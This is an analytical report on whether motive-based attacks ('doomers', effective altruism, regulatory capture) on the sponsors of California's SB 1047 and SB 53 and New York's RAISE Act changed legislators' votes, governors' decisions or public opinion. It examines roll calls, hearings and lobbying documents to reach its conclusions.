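# Did attacks on the sponsors of AI safety bills change votes, vetoes or public opinion?

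## The bills, their sponsors and the attacks made on them

Legislators in California and New York passed three bills in 2024 and 2025 that set safety rules for developers of frontier models, the most capable and expensive AI systems. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed its successor, SB 53, a year later. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Technology companies and investors fought all three. Much of their opposition concerned what the bills would do, but some concerned the people behind them. Opponents described the bills as the work of effective altruists, of "doomers", or of AI companies that wanted to shut out rivals. It is hard to tell whether these descriptions, fair or not, changed a vote, a governor's decision or anyone's opinion, because so much else influenced the bills at the same time.

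### The three bills

SB 1047 required the most of developers among the three bills. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February 2024. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required the developer of such a model to write a safety protocol before training began, guard the model against theft and misuse, keep the ability to shut it down and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. It also barred the developer from releasing a model that carried an "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm". The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes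 committed by a model with little human oversight; or other harm of similar severity.

The April 2024 version of the bill went further, requiring developers to certify to a new state Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury, whether they could rule out dangerous capabilities. Wiener's August amendments replaced the criminal penalty with a civil one and removed the division, as Brice (2024) reported in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*. A Board of Frontier Models stayed in the text. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), three outside groups promoted the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (the lobbying arm of an AI research nonprofit), Economic Security California Action (an economic-policy group) and Encode Justice (a youth organisation).

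After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and Wiener based SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on their June 2025 report. The law requires disclosure but has no shutdown requirement or state-imposed testing regime. Its main duties apply to developers that pass the 10^26 threshold and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, issue a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if harm is imminent. The law also protects whistleblowers and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, in *SB 53* (2025), credited the bill to Economic Security California Action, Encode and a newer group, the Secure AI Project. The list no longer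 included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which opponents had singled out the year before.

Two Democrats, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating changes with both men, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. The law resembles SB 53 but has shorter deadlines and a dedicated regulator. Large developers must write, publish and follow detailed safety plans and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by developer fees, enforces the law, and fines for repeat violations reach $3 million. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) credits the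 two legislators and no outside group.

"Sponsor" means different things in the two states. In New York, the sponsors of a bill are the legislators who carry it. California calls that legislator the author and uses "sponsor" for an outside organisation that promotes the bill. Even people who follow Sacramento closely mix the two terms. A California State Assembly committee wrote that SB 53 "is sponsored by" the three groups, while the law firm Fisher Phillips called Wiener its sponsor. Here, "author" means the legislator, "backing group" means the organisation, and "sponsor" covers both. Opponents could attack either, and in California they mostly attacked a backing group, while in New York they attacked Bores.

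### The attacks

Two of the charges are older than the bills. In June 2023 Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), published an essay that borrowed a story about Prohibition, in which Baptists campaigned against alcohol out of conviction and bootleggers got rich from the ban. "The Baptists are naive ideologues, the Bootleggers are cynical operators," Andreessen wrote (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2023). He thought the bootleggers usually win through regulatory capture, in which established firms shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. The essay cast people who fear AI catastrophe as the Baptists. Andreessen was already calling them "doomers", a mostly hostile label.

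One line of attack was that the bills' sponsors were tied by money and networks to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. Some EA donors pay for work on catastrophic AI risk. In August 2024, with SB 1047 close to its final votes, the AI policy writer Dean W. Ball made this charge in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, published by the technology site Pirate Wires. He wrote that the Center for AI Safety had co-sponsored the bill, "drafting it in all but name", and attributed Wiener's persistence partly to "Effective Altruists' longstanding influence" over him. Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, had already tweeted "EA just doing EA things" in reply to a list of EA-affiliated groups that supported the bill, as Goldman (2024) reported in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*.

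A fair amount of this was true. Open Philanthropy, the main grant-maker in the EA world, did fund the Center for AI Safety, and Ball put the total at nearly $10 million. He also noted that the center's head, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded a startup that might have sold compliance services under the bill. Hendrycks announced that he would divest after Pirate Wires covered it. The evidence that Wiener was under EA influence is much weaker. Ball's main evidence is that Open Philanthropy had given $500,000 to a pro-housing group by the time that group sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills, which shows little more than that Open Philanthropy and Wiener had a common ally. By Ball's own account, the center set up its lobbying arm because policymakers, including Wiener, kept asking it for help. He also left out the other two groups backing the bill, which fit his account less well. Sunny Gandhi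 of Encode Justice told Goldman that his organisation tried to stick to "super-reasonable issues" and had not expected such a large counter-offensive.

The same charge reached New York late in 2025. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates), named Bores its first target that November. Its spokesman, Josh Vlasto, told a reporter that Bores was acting as a catspaw of the EA movement, in the reporter's paraphrase (Weigel, 2025, *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*). Bores replied, "It sounds like they're searching for a boogeyman." There was some evidence of support from within the movement, though not much. A post on its online forum that October, *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, urged readers to give to his congressional campaign, and a commenter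 praised the "EA-minded staff around him". The post's writer stressed that he spoke for himself and not for the movement.

"Doomer" attacks target sponsors' beliefs and often their donors as well. In *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, an August 2024 post in his newsletter From the New World, Brian Chau, who ran the advocacy group Alliance for the Future, wrote that SB 1047 existed to soothe the "baseless, non-empirical concerns of unscientific Doomer billionaires" who paid the salaries at the Center for AI Safety. After the veto, From the New World named the billionaires as Sam Bankman-Fried, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn. Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was by then in prison for fraud, so naming him also associated the bill with a convicted criminal.

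Chau had a basis for this too, since Hendrycks had publicly put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 80 percent. Wiener answered that the bill's purpose did not depend on anybody's views about extinction. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) complained that opponents "regularly dismiss bill supporters as 'doomers'" and wrote that science-fiction risks "are not the focus of this legislation". He pointed instead to engineered pathogens and to cyberattacks on power grids and banks. The bill's definition of critical harm mostly supports him, though one of its several clauses covers a model that causes mass casualties while acting with little human oversight, which is close to what doomers worry about.

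On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, made the capture charge against a company rather than activists. He accused Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and held it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, but only about a week before the legislature's final vote, after three nonprofits had promoted the bill for months. The year before, it had first held back from SB 1047 and then given lukewarm approval to the amended version. Other large developers did not act as if they wanted regulation for their own benefit. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed SB 1047, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, a supporter's account. SB 53 also puts its heaviest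 duties on companies of Anthropic's size and spares small ones. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the accusation "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

Supporters of the bills also questioned their opponents' motives. Hendrycks told Bloomberg that venture capitalists would probably oppose SB 1047 "irrespective of its content". When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Gounardes said that "big tech oligarchs" were happy to put profits ahead of safety. Legislators in both states would therefore have heard competing claims about who was behind the fight, and any effect of one side's claims has to be weighed against the effect of the other's.

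### Motive and substance

A motive-based attack is an argument against a bill based on who backs it and why, while a substantive objection is based on the bill's content or effects. "This is a doomer bill" is a motive-based attack and "the risks are speculative" is a substantive objection, though the same person may make both. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the argument would change if someone else had written the same text. If a senator with no ties to the AI safety world had introduced SB 1047, the doomer label would have had no basis, but the complaint about speculative risks would have had the same merit.

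Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August 2024 in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She argued that SB 1047 was skewed toward "hypothetical existential risks" and neglected demonstrable ones such as discrimination and deepfakes, that the science of AI safety testing was too immature to legislate on, and that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models. She also told Wiener she was "confident of the good intentions" he had. Days later Chau quoted her statement about the amended bill, which again dealt only with evidence, thresholds, open-source liability and federal responsibility. He then said he would make explicit what she had implied, and brought up doomer billionaires. Lofgren had not implied this, at least in writing. Her letter made substantive objections to the bill, so it should not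 be counted as a success for the doomer attack.

Critics used the word "capture" both to object to a bill's effects and to attack its backers' motives. Anjney Midha, a partner at a16z, called SB 1047 "blatant regulatory capture" in June 2024. Midha (2024) predicted in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* that large companies with "armies of lawyers and lobbyists" would bend the bill's vague definitions to their advantage and that startups could not. That would be a reason to vote no whatever the backers' motives. Sacks attacked motives by accusing a specific firm of planning capture. A newspaper reader could easily take the two claims for the same point. Midha's colleagues kept to substance when they addressed Wiener directly, and their formal letter of 2 August opened by calling his intentions "laudable" (a16z, 2024).

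A substantive attack, meaning one about the bill itself, can still be inaccurate. Y Combinator told founders that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", and Wiener (2024) answered in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that perjury requires a knowing lie. Attacks on motive can also be fair. A legislator who relies on a backing group for technical advice has good reason to ask who funds it and whether its director owns a company that stands to gain, so the Hendrycks startup was a legitimate thing to report.

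### What would count as an effect

An attack had an effect if a vote, a decision or an opinion would have been different without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened in the summer of 2024 without Ball's article, so the evidence has to come from comparisons, and the order of events limits which comparisons are possible. The dates for SB 1047 below come from FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

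| Date | Bills | Attacks on motives |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | | Andreessen's "Baptists and Bootleggers" essay |
| September 2023 | Wiener publishes an outline of SB 1047 | |
| February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 | |
| May 2024 | California Senate passes SB 1047 | |
| July 2024 | | Press reports Tan's "EA just doing EA things" |
| August 2024 | Wiener amends SB 1047; both houses pass the final text | Ball's and Chau's articles |
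| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | |
| June 2025 | New York Legislature passes the RAISE Act | |
| September 2025 | California Legislature passes SB 53; Newsom signs it | |
| October 2025 | | Sacks accuses Anthropic of a capture strategy |
| November 2025 | | Leading the Future targets Bores |
| December 2025 | Hochul signs the RAISE Act | |

Sacks's post came two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, so it cannot have affected any California decision on that bill. It could only have influenced Hochul's choice in December or the fight in Washington over preemption, meaning federal rules that block state laws. Vlasto's remark about Bores also came five months after the New York Legislature voted.

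SB 1047 gives the best chance of a before-and-after comparison. Trade groups for the largest technology companies had opposed it from February, but startup investors and engineers became vocal only around May and June, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. Most of the attacks on EA and doomers therefore fall between the Senate's vote in May and the final votes in late August, but so do most of the other events that might have changed votes. In August alone, Wiener rewrote parts of the bill, Lofgren sent her letter, OpenAI came out against it, Anthropic softened toward it, and eight members of Congress asked Newsom for a veto. A legislator who cooled on SB 1047 that summer could have been responding to any of these. The RAISE Act presents the same problem, because its opponents spent millions on lobbying, by its sponsors' count, and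 President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws shortly before Hochul signed.

For these reasons, a change that follows an attack is weak evidence that the attack caused it. The evidence would be stronger if the legislator or governor had repeated the charge, or if only those who had heard it changed their position. Experiments that show the charge to a randomly chosen group remove the competing explanations, but their subjects are ordinary respondents, so the results may not apply to a state senator who is also being lobbied.

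An attack might also have changed votes indirectly. Midha told podcast listeners to call their Assembly members and to post online, where he said many legislators do pay attention. If talk of doomers and EA money persuaded founders to call, and their calls changed a vote, the attack had an effect even if the legislator heard only about compliance costs. The legislative record would contain almost no evidence of this. This would also have required the attack to prompt calls from people who would not otherwise have made them, and many of the founders and investors who heard it already had commercial reasons to call.

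## How legislators voted before and after the attacks

The before-and-after comparison for SB 1047 uses two California Senate votes, on 21 May and 29 August 2024. The August vote was a concurrence vote, in which the chamber where a bill first passed decides whether to accept the other chamber's changes. The Assembly held its only floor vote on the bill on 28 August. SB 53 went through the same three steps in 2025, before Sacks made his charge against Anthropic, so it offers a rough comparison. The vote totals come from LegiScan's *CA SB1047*, LegiScan's *CA SB53* and FastDemocracy.

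| Vote | Date | Yes | No | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, Senate | 21 May 2024 | 32 | 1 | 7 |
| SB 1047, Assembly | 28 August 2024 | 48 | 16 | 15 |
| SB 1047, Senate concurrence | 29 August 2024 | 30 | 9 | 1 |
| SB 53, Senate | 28 May 2025 | 37 | 0 | 3 |
| SB 53, Assembly | 12 September 2025 | 59 | 7 | 14 |
| SB 53, Senate concurrence | 13 September 2025 | 29 | 8 | 3 |

In California, an ordinary bill needs a majority of all the seats in a chamber, however many members are present. That is 21 votes in the Senate (California State Senate, *Senate Daily File*, 2025) and 41 in the Assembly (California State Assembly, *Unfinished Business*, 2026). Not voting therefore hurts a bill as much as voting no, and it leaves less to quote against the member at the next election.

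### The two Senate votes

Noes in the Senate rose from one to nine over the summer. That looks like a collapse until one sorts the senators by party.

Senator Marie Alvarado-Gil changed party after the Senate first passed SB 1047 and before the bill came back. Open States' *Vote on SR 96* (2024) still lists her as a Democrat on 3 June. She announced on 8 August that she was joining the Republicans, and a later Open States roll lists her as one of nine. The Senate therefore went from 32 Democrats and 8 Republicans to 31 Democrats and 9 Republicans.

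The votes closely match those numbers. In May, the 32 yes votes equalled the number of Democrats, and the one no and seven abstentions together equalled the number of Republicans. In August, the nine noes equalled the number of Republicans, and the bill got 30 of a possible 31 Democratic votes. This suggests that seven Republicans went from not voting to voting no, Alvarado-Gil went from yes to no as she changed party, and one Democrat no longer voted yes.

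The May vote probably did not follow party lines exactly. Ben Allen, a Democrat, had voted for the bill in the Judiciary Committee on 2 April, according to Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024), but he answered none of the first five bill votes on 21 May, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Floor* (2024). If he was still away when SB 1047 came up, one Republican must have voted yes to make 32. Either way, at least one senator switched from yes to no, because May's one opponent and seven abstainers could account for only eight of the nine no votes in August. The most likely is Alvarado-Gil, whose change of party would be enough to explain the switch. She had already sided with the Republicans on a hospital-closure bill on 21 May, while still a Democrat.

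Josh Becker, whose district is in Silicon Valley, is the Democrat one would most expect to have turned against the bill. He voted for it in the Appropriations Committee on 16 May, according to Open States. He could have been the only Democrat to vote no in August, but only if one of the nine Republicans abstained or voted yes. If all nine Republicans voted no, they cast every no vote, and the most Becker can have done is not vote. Two Democratic noes would have required at least one Republican to vote yes, which is hard to believe because no Republican on the Judiciary or Appropriations committee had backed the bill that spring. The bill therefore lost one vote over the summer, or at most very few, among the Senate's Democrats, whose votes decided the result.

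Republicans, who had never supported SB 1047, account for nearly all the visible movement. Roger Niello and Scott Wilk did not vote in the Judiciary Committee, Brian Jones and Kelly Seyarto did not vote in Appropriations, and most of their colleagues seem to have done the same on the floor in May. They were willing to vote no on other bills. On the morning of the first floor vote on SB 1047, all eight opposed SB 1001, a bill on the death penalty and intellectual disability. They avoided voting on SB 1047 in particular, and by August they openly opposed it.

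The usual explanation, that party lines harden at the end of a session, is partly right. Two days after the SB 1047 concurrence, the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes to a bill on electric-vehicle batteries by 29–8, according to the California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary For 8/31/2024* (2024). A 30–9 vote looks routine beside that. But Republicans unanimously opposed SB 1001 in May, so the calendar cannot be the whole explanation. The May vote on SB 1047 was the unusual one, because most Republicans did not oppose a bill they would normally vote against. This was probably because few people outside the trade associations were publicly criticizing it yet, and criticism over the summer then led Republicans to oppose it. That criticism included attacks on EA and doomers as well as warnings about startups and open models, and their effects cannot be separated using the roll call.

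Senate votes against SB 53 rose from zero in May 2025 to eight in September, the same increase as for SB 1047, which had gone from one to nine. SB 53 passed before the most prominent attack on its supporters. It also lost eight yes votes between the two Senate votes, while SB 1047 lost two. If the 2024 attacks had an unusual effect on the Senate, we would expect SB 1047's votes to have shifted more than SB 53's, but they did not.

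The comparison is weakened because the two bills changed in opposite directions between votes. The Senate first passed SB 53 in May 2025, before the June expert report that supplied its main duties, so senators who voted yes in spring and no in September were judging a more demanding bill. SB 1047 went through five rounds of Assembly amendments between its two Senate votes, and the August rounds softened it, which should have won back votes or at least held them. The number of no votes still rose, which is mild evidence that publicity did more than the text to harden Republican opposition in 2024. However, publicity about the bill's content would have that effect as well as publicity about its backers.

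### The Assembly vote

Sources give three different totals for the Assembly vote. Early news reports gave 41–9, Wiener's office gave 49–15, and the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) gives the official count, 48–16. Members can add or change votes later in the day as long as the result stands, so early counts are too low. The news reports almost certainly used the tally from when the bill reached the 41 votes it needed to pass, before seven more ayes and seven more noes were added.

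In the final count, nine Republicans and seven Democrats voted no. The Republicans may have voted promptly while the Democrats waited until their votes could no longer defeat a colleague's bill, but the totals are consistent with other explanations too. Wiener's office gave the count as 49–15, one more yes and one fewer no than the official count, as if one member had switched from yes to no. But the Journal lists vote changes for several other bills that day and none for SB 1047, so 49–15 may just be a miscount.

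The seven Democrats were Jasmeet Bains, Jacqui Irwin, Evan Low, Kevin McCarty, Cottie Petrie-Norris, Luz Rivas and Avelino Valencia. Two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, voted yes. Of the fifteen members who did not vote, Sabrina Cervantes and Liz Ortega were on sick leave, and the others were six Republicans and seven Democrats.

How the same members voted on other contested bills that day helps show whether seven Democratic no votes is a lot. The party counts below are out of the 60 Democrats and 17 Republicans who attended.

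| Bill, 28 August 2024 | Result | Democrats voting no | Democrats present, not voting | Republicans voting no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (AI safety) | 48–16 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| SB 1216 (transportation) | 54–18 | 1 | 5 | 17 |
| AB 1840 (housing) | 53–18 | 1 | 6 | 17 |
| AB 2801 (tenancy) | 52–16 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| AB 2655 (election deepfakes) | 59–8 | 0 | 1 | 8 |

The vote on SB 1047 was much less partisan than the votes on the transportation, housing and tenancy bills. Barely half the Republicans opposed it, and far more Democrats broke with their party than on any of the other four bills. The seven dissenters were open to regulating technology. All of them voted that day for AB 2655, which imposed duties on large online platforms regarding deceptive election content, and Irwin had her own AI bill on the disclosure of training data.

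The table also helps in interpreting the abstentions, which might conceal quiet opposition. Most of the members who abstained certainly did so by choice. All thirteen members who attended but did not vote on SB 1047 appear among the 77 ayes on the next bill in the Journal, a product-safety measure. Even if some of them added that vote later, they could have added one to SB 1047 too. Members also use abstention deliberately. On the tenancy bill, Valencia and Freddie Rodriguez changed their votes from "aye" to "not voting" after the roll had closed. Stephanie Nguyen, one of the seven Democrats, was presiding over the chamber during the SB 1047 vote, which may or may not explain why she did not vote.

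SB 1047's seven Democratic abstentions were at the top of the normal range of five to seven for a bill that made some Democrats uncomfortable. The bill stood out for its Democratic no votes. In all, 14 Democrats who were present either voted no or abstained, compared with six to eight on the transportation, housing and tenancy bills. SB 1047 therefore lost perhaps six to eight more Democratic votes than such bills usually do. The attacks can account for at most that many Assembly votes, and only if OpenAI's opposition, Lofgren's letter, the veto request from members of Congress and months of lobbying on compliance costs changed none.

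Irwin supported the bill in the Assembly's privacy committee on 18 June, according to Open States, and opposed it on the floor ten weeks later. Seven other committee members voted yes in June. Six of them voted yes again on the floor, and the seventh, Ortega, was at home sick. The committee's three Republicans, Joe Patterson, Diane Dixon and Josh Hoover, abstained in June and voted no in August, as the Senate's Republicans appear to have done. Only one of the seven Democrats who voted both times switched to no, a small loss given how much opponents had said against the bill that summer.

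Opposition grew from stage to stage. The privacy committee approved the bill 8–0, the Judiciary Committee 9–1 on 2 July, the Appropriations Committee 11–3 on 15 August, and the full Assembly 48–16. The share of votes cast against it rose from zero to 10 percent, 21 percent and 25 percent. Each vote was taken by a different group of people, so the increase does not show that anyone changed their mind, but opposition grew in the Senate too. Opposition to SB 53 also grew, but less, with no votes against it in its first two Assembly committees, one in each of the next two, and 11 percent on the floor.

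If the attacks worked indirectly, through calls from founders and engineers, the effect should have been strongest where those people live. Low, who represented part of Silicon Valley and was running for Congress there, voted no. But Marc Berman, whose district included Palo Alto, voted yes, as did Diane Papan from San Mateo County and both of San Francisco's members, Matt Haney and Phil Ting. The other six Democratic noes came from Bakersfield, Sacramento and Southern California. This suggests that calls were not decisive for the members who should have received the most of them, though Bay Area members may have received plenty and ignored them.

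### Whether any result could have flipped

The attacks did not change whether SB 1047 passed the legislature. It had seven votes to spare in the Assembly and nine in the Senate. Even if the attacks caused all seven Democratic no votes and all seven Democratic abstentions in the Assembly, and every vote the bill lost in the Senate, they only narrowed its margin.

The missing votes could in principle have mattered for overriding a veto, which takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. SB 1047 had enough votes in the Senate, with 30, but its 48 in the Assembly were six short. The estimated six to eight extra Democratic defections would just cover that gap, so if the attacks caused all of them, they may have kept the bill from a veto-proof majority on paper. That majority would have made little difference, because California's legislature had not overridden a governor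 in more than forty years, and members who vote for a bill before their party's governor has decided on it do not necessarily vote against him afterwards.

The vote could also have made it easier for Newsom to veto the bill, since a 48–16 result with seven Democrats opposed shows less support than 59–7 would. The reasons he gave for the veto don't mention the vote.

### SB 53, New York and the US Senate

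SB 53 received 59 yes votes and seven noes in the Assembly, eleven more yes votes and nine fewer noes than its predecessor. Republicans held 20 of the 80 seats by then, and at most seven of them voted against the bill. By contrast, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2025) records that 18 of them opposed SB 57, an electricity bill, on the same day. SB 53 also received 29 votes in the Senate, so it had two-thirds majorities in both chambers.

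This counts against the claim that the attacks did lasting damage. If legislators had come to see Wiener's AI bills as an EA project, his second one, SB 53, should have started at a disadvantage a few months later, but it passed its first floor vote with no votes against. However, SB 53 was a milder bill and no longer had the backing of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which weakens this evidence. The attacks could have caused both changes and so led to the easy votes in 2025. Roll calls can't show whether they did, because they record only how members voted on the bill in front of them.

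New York's votes were even more lopsided. In June 2025 the State Senate passed the RAISE Act 58–1 and the State Assembly passed it 119–22. Democrats held 41 of the 63 Senate seats and 103 of the 150 Assembly seats, so at least 17 Republican senators and 16 Republican Assembly members voted yes. To stop the bill, opponents would have needed to change the votes of 27 senators or 44 Assembly members. Both votes came before the campaign against Bores, which began in November, and there are no later votes to compare them with. They do show that two years of general talk about doomers and regulatory capture had not made frontier-AI safety a partisan issue in Albany.

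The most cited federal vote is the least informative about what legislators believed. On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to strike a ban on state AI laws from the budget bill, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against. The House had passed a ten-year version of the ban in May. The ban would have blocked bills like SB 53 and the RAISE Act whatever anyone thought of their sponsors, so the vote was a large practical victory for the sponsors' side. But Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had negotiated a five-year ban with Ted Cruz of Texas, its main supporter, before she abandoned the deal and moved to strike the provision altogether. Cruz voted to strike it too once it was clearly going to lose. The 99 therefore included senators who still wanted to preempt state AI laws.

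Much of the opposition to the ban also had little to do with catastrophic risk. Blackburn was concerned about child safety and protecting musicians in her state, and Republican governors objected to losing their power to legislate. Senators with a low opinion of effective altruists could therefore still have voted with the 99.

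## What opponents told legislators and what legislators said

Opponents made their charges about effective altruists and doomers in newsletters, articles and social media posts, but argued almost entirely about the bills when they addressed California's legislators directly. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert*, the last appeal to legislators from the business coalition against SB 1047 before the final votes, contains nothing about who promoted the bill or why. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a campaign page by the technology lobby Chamber of Progress, raises regulatory capture only by quoting an ally. At three committee hearings on the two California bills, nobody mentioned effective altruism or doomers, and regulatory capture came up at one of them.

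| Document or hearing | EA or doomers | Capture | Main objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Judiciary Committee on SB 1047, 2 April 2024 | No | Yes, as a "regulatory moat" | Vague duties, liability for other people's misuse, burden on new developers |
| Assembly privacy committee on SB 1047, 18 June 2024 | No | No | Liability, shutdown rules, harm to small firms that build on large models |
| Lofgren's letter to Wiener, 7 August 2024 | No | No | Immature science, neglect of present harms, damage to open models |
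| California Chamber of Commerce alert, 23 August 2024 | No | No | Federal responsibility, liability, checks on cloud customers, vague definitions |
| Chamber of Progress campaign page, 2024 | No | Yes, in an ally's words | Perjury, vagueness, free speech, burden on startups |
| Assembly privacy committee on SB 53, 11 September 2025 | No | No | Witnesses referred members to their letters |

### What opponents put in writing

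The Chamber of Commerce coalition sent its alert five days before the Assembly vote. It mainly argued that the federal government should set the rules, citing draft guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute had issued in July. It compared the bill's liability rules to holding an engine designer responsible for any dangerous product that someone else builds around the engine. The coalition also objected that cloud companies would have to collect personal data from large customers and predict what those customers meant to train. It thought the definition of critical harm was broad enough to cover automated phishing, and that a bill based on computing power and cost would miss dangerous models that were cheap and efficient. None of these arguments depended on a legislator's view of the Center for AI Safety.

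The coalition made a point of acknowledging that Wiener meant well. It called the bill "well-intentioned" and quoted Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, who had called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li called it "well-meaning" in a *Fortune* commentary that the state Chamber (CalChamber) passed on to its members. Lofgren and a16z had made similar concessions in their letters to Wiener. They had a practical reason to do so. Wiener chaired the Senate's budget committee, as a colleague reminded him at the April hearing, and lobbyists who would need his goodwill on other bills had little to gain by calling him a puppet.

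The closest thing in these documents to the doomer charge is a statement by AI researchers at seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California. They wrote that the bill would do damage "in the service of questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical public benefits", and they criticised the forecasting of AI risk as unscientific, according to CalChamber. Someone who thinks doomers are cranks could have written this, but it is a complaint about evidence, like Lofgren's objection to "hypothetical existential risks".

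Chamber of Progress's campaign page is more revealing because it includes some of the people who attacked the sponsors elsewhere. It lists Brian Chau's Alliance for the Future among the bill's opponents and quotes at length from a newspaper article by Dean Ball. In the article, Ball imagined an attacker who writes his own malicious code and asks a chatbot only for a polished email to trick a water plant's staff. Ball thought developers might face a perjury investigation over such a case, and compared this to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang. He did not mention effective altruism there. Perhaps he thought the EA argument would work better on readers of Pirate Wires than on those of an Orange County newspaper, or perhaps he came to it later in the summer.

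The page's only attack on motives comes from a group called Freedom with AI, which described the bill as "a play for regulatory capture" by large companies that keep their models closed. Chamber of Progress was in an awkward position to relay this claim because its own members included the big corporations.

### What legislators said about SB 1047

The fullest discussion of capture took place in the Senate Judiciary Committee on 2 April 2024, in an exchange transcribed by CalMatters, a California news organisation. Jess Miers, a lawyer for Chamber of Progress, said the bill built a "regulatory moat around incumbent firms". The committee's chair, Thomas Umberg, asked her to explain, because he thought the bill covered only some of the very largest companies. She answered that it put its duties on developers of new models and spared "derivative" models, which are built from existing ones. She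 said computing power would keep getting cheaper, so the threshold of 10^26 operations might catch newcomers within a few years. Her argument is weakened by the fact that the firms training the largest new models were mostly the incumbents. Umberg nevertheless called it "a legitimate concern" and asked her for bill language.

Miers predicted the bill's effects but did not accuse its backers of planning them. Wiener, however, questioned his opponents' motives. He told the committee that Chamber of Progress counted Google, Meta, Amazon and Uber among its members, and asked senators why big companies would complain about a bill that favoured them. That was a fair reason to be suspicious of Miers, but it did not answer her point about falling costs. Senator Dave Min, a Democrat, also wondered about the opponents' motives, and worried that lobbyists fighting the bill might later cite it in Washington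 as proof that Congress need not act.

The capture argument may have helped to change the bill's text. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, the version before the committee covered any model above 10^26 operations, as well as smaller ones that could be expected to perform as well. By June, it covered a newly trained model only if the computing also cost more than $100 million, so newcomers would no longer be covered just because computing had become cheaper. Wiener had told Umberg he would not promise amendments on this point, and many other critics were raising the same worry about startups, so the change cannot be credited to Miers alone. Because this argument was about the bill's effects, legislators could respond by moving a threshold, but they had no comparable way to amend a bill in response to a claim about its backers' beliefs.

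Senators gave other reasons for hesitating. Min doubted that the state could hire good enough regulators, but he voted yes. Roger Niello, a Republican, thought California could do little if other states and countries did nothing. He withheld his vote but complimented Wiener for taking on the subject, and he urged people to watch *2001: A Space Odyssey* for the scene in which the computer HAL turns on the astronauts. "It seemed fanciful then, but it's real," he said. Opponents soon began mocking this kind of fear as doomerism.

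Umberg's remarks also bear on the indirect route, in which attacks prompt founders to call and the calls move votes. He had received two letters against the bill and "a bazillion phone calls". This was in early April, before startup investors became vocal and months before the articles on EA influence, so those articles evidently did not prompt the calls. He did not say who the callers were or what they objected to.

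The Assembly's privacy committee took up the bill on 18 June. In the analysis they gave members beforehand, committee staff treated fear of extinction as a good reason to legislate. The analysis opened with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned of a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". Staff then called the bill "a strong framework for effective oversight" of that danger. They also reproduced the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk, noting that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed it. Staff named the Center's lobbying arm as a backer of the bill and still used the Center's statement as evidence.

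At the hearing, recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), Wiener complained of "scare tactics online", referring to the claim that the bill would cover tiny startups. That claim was an attack on the bill rather than its sponsors. The opposition's lead witness, who ran a San Diego weather-forecasting company, conceded that the bill would not cover his current models but warned that limits on the largest models would indirectly affect firms like his. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, remarked that nobody had objected to her directly about the definition of critical harm.

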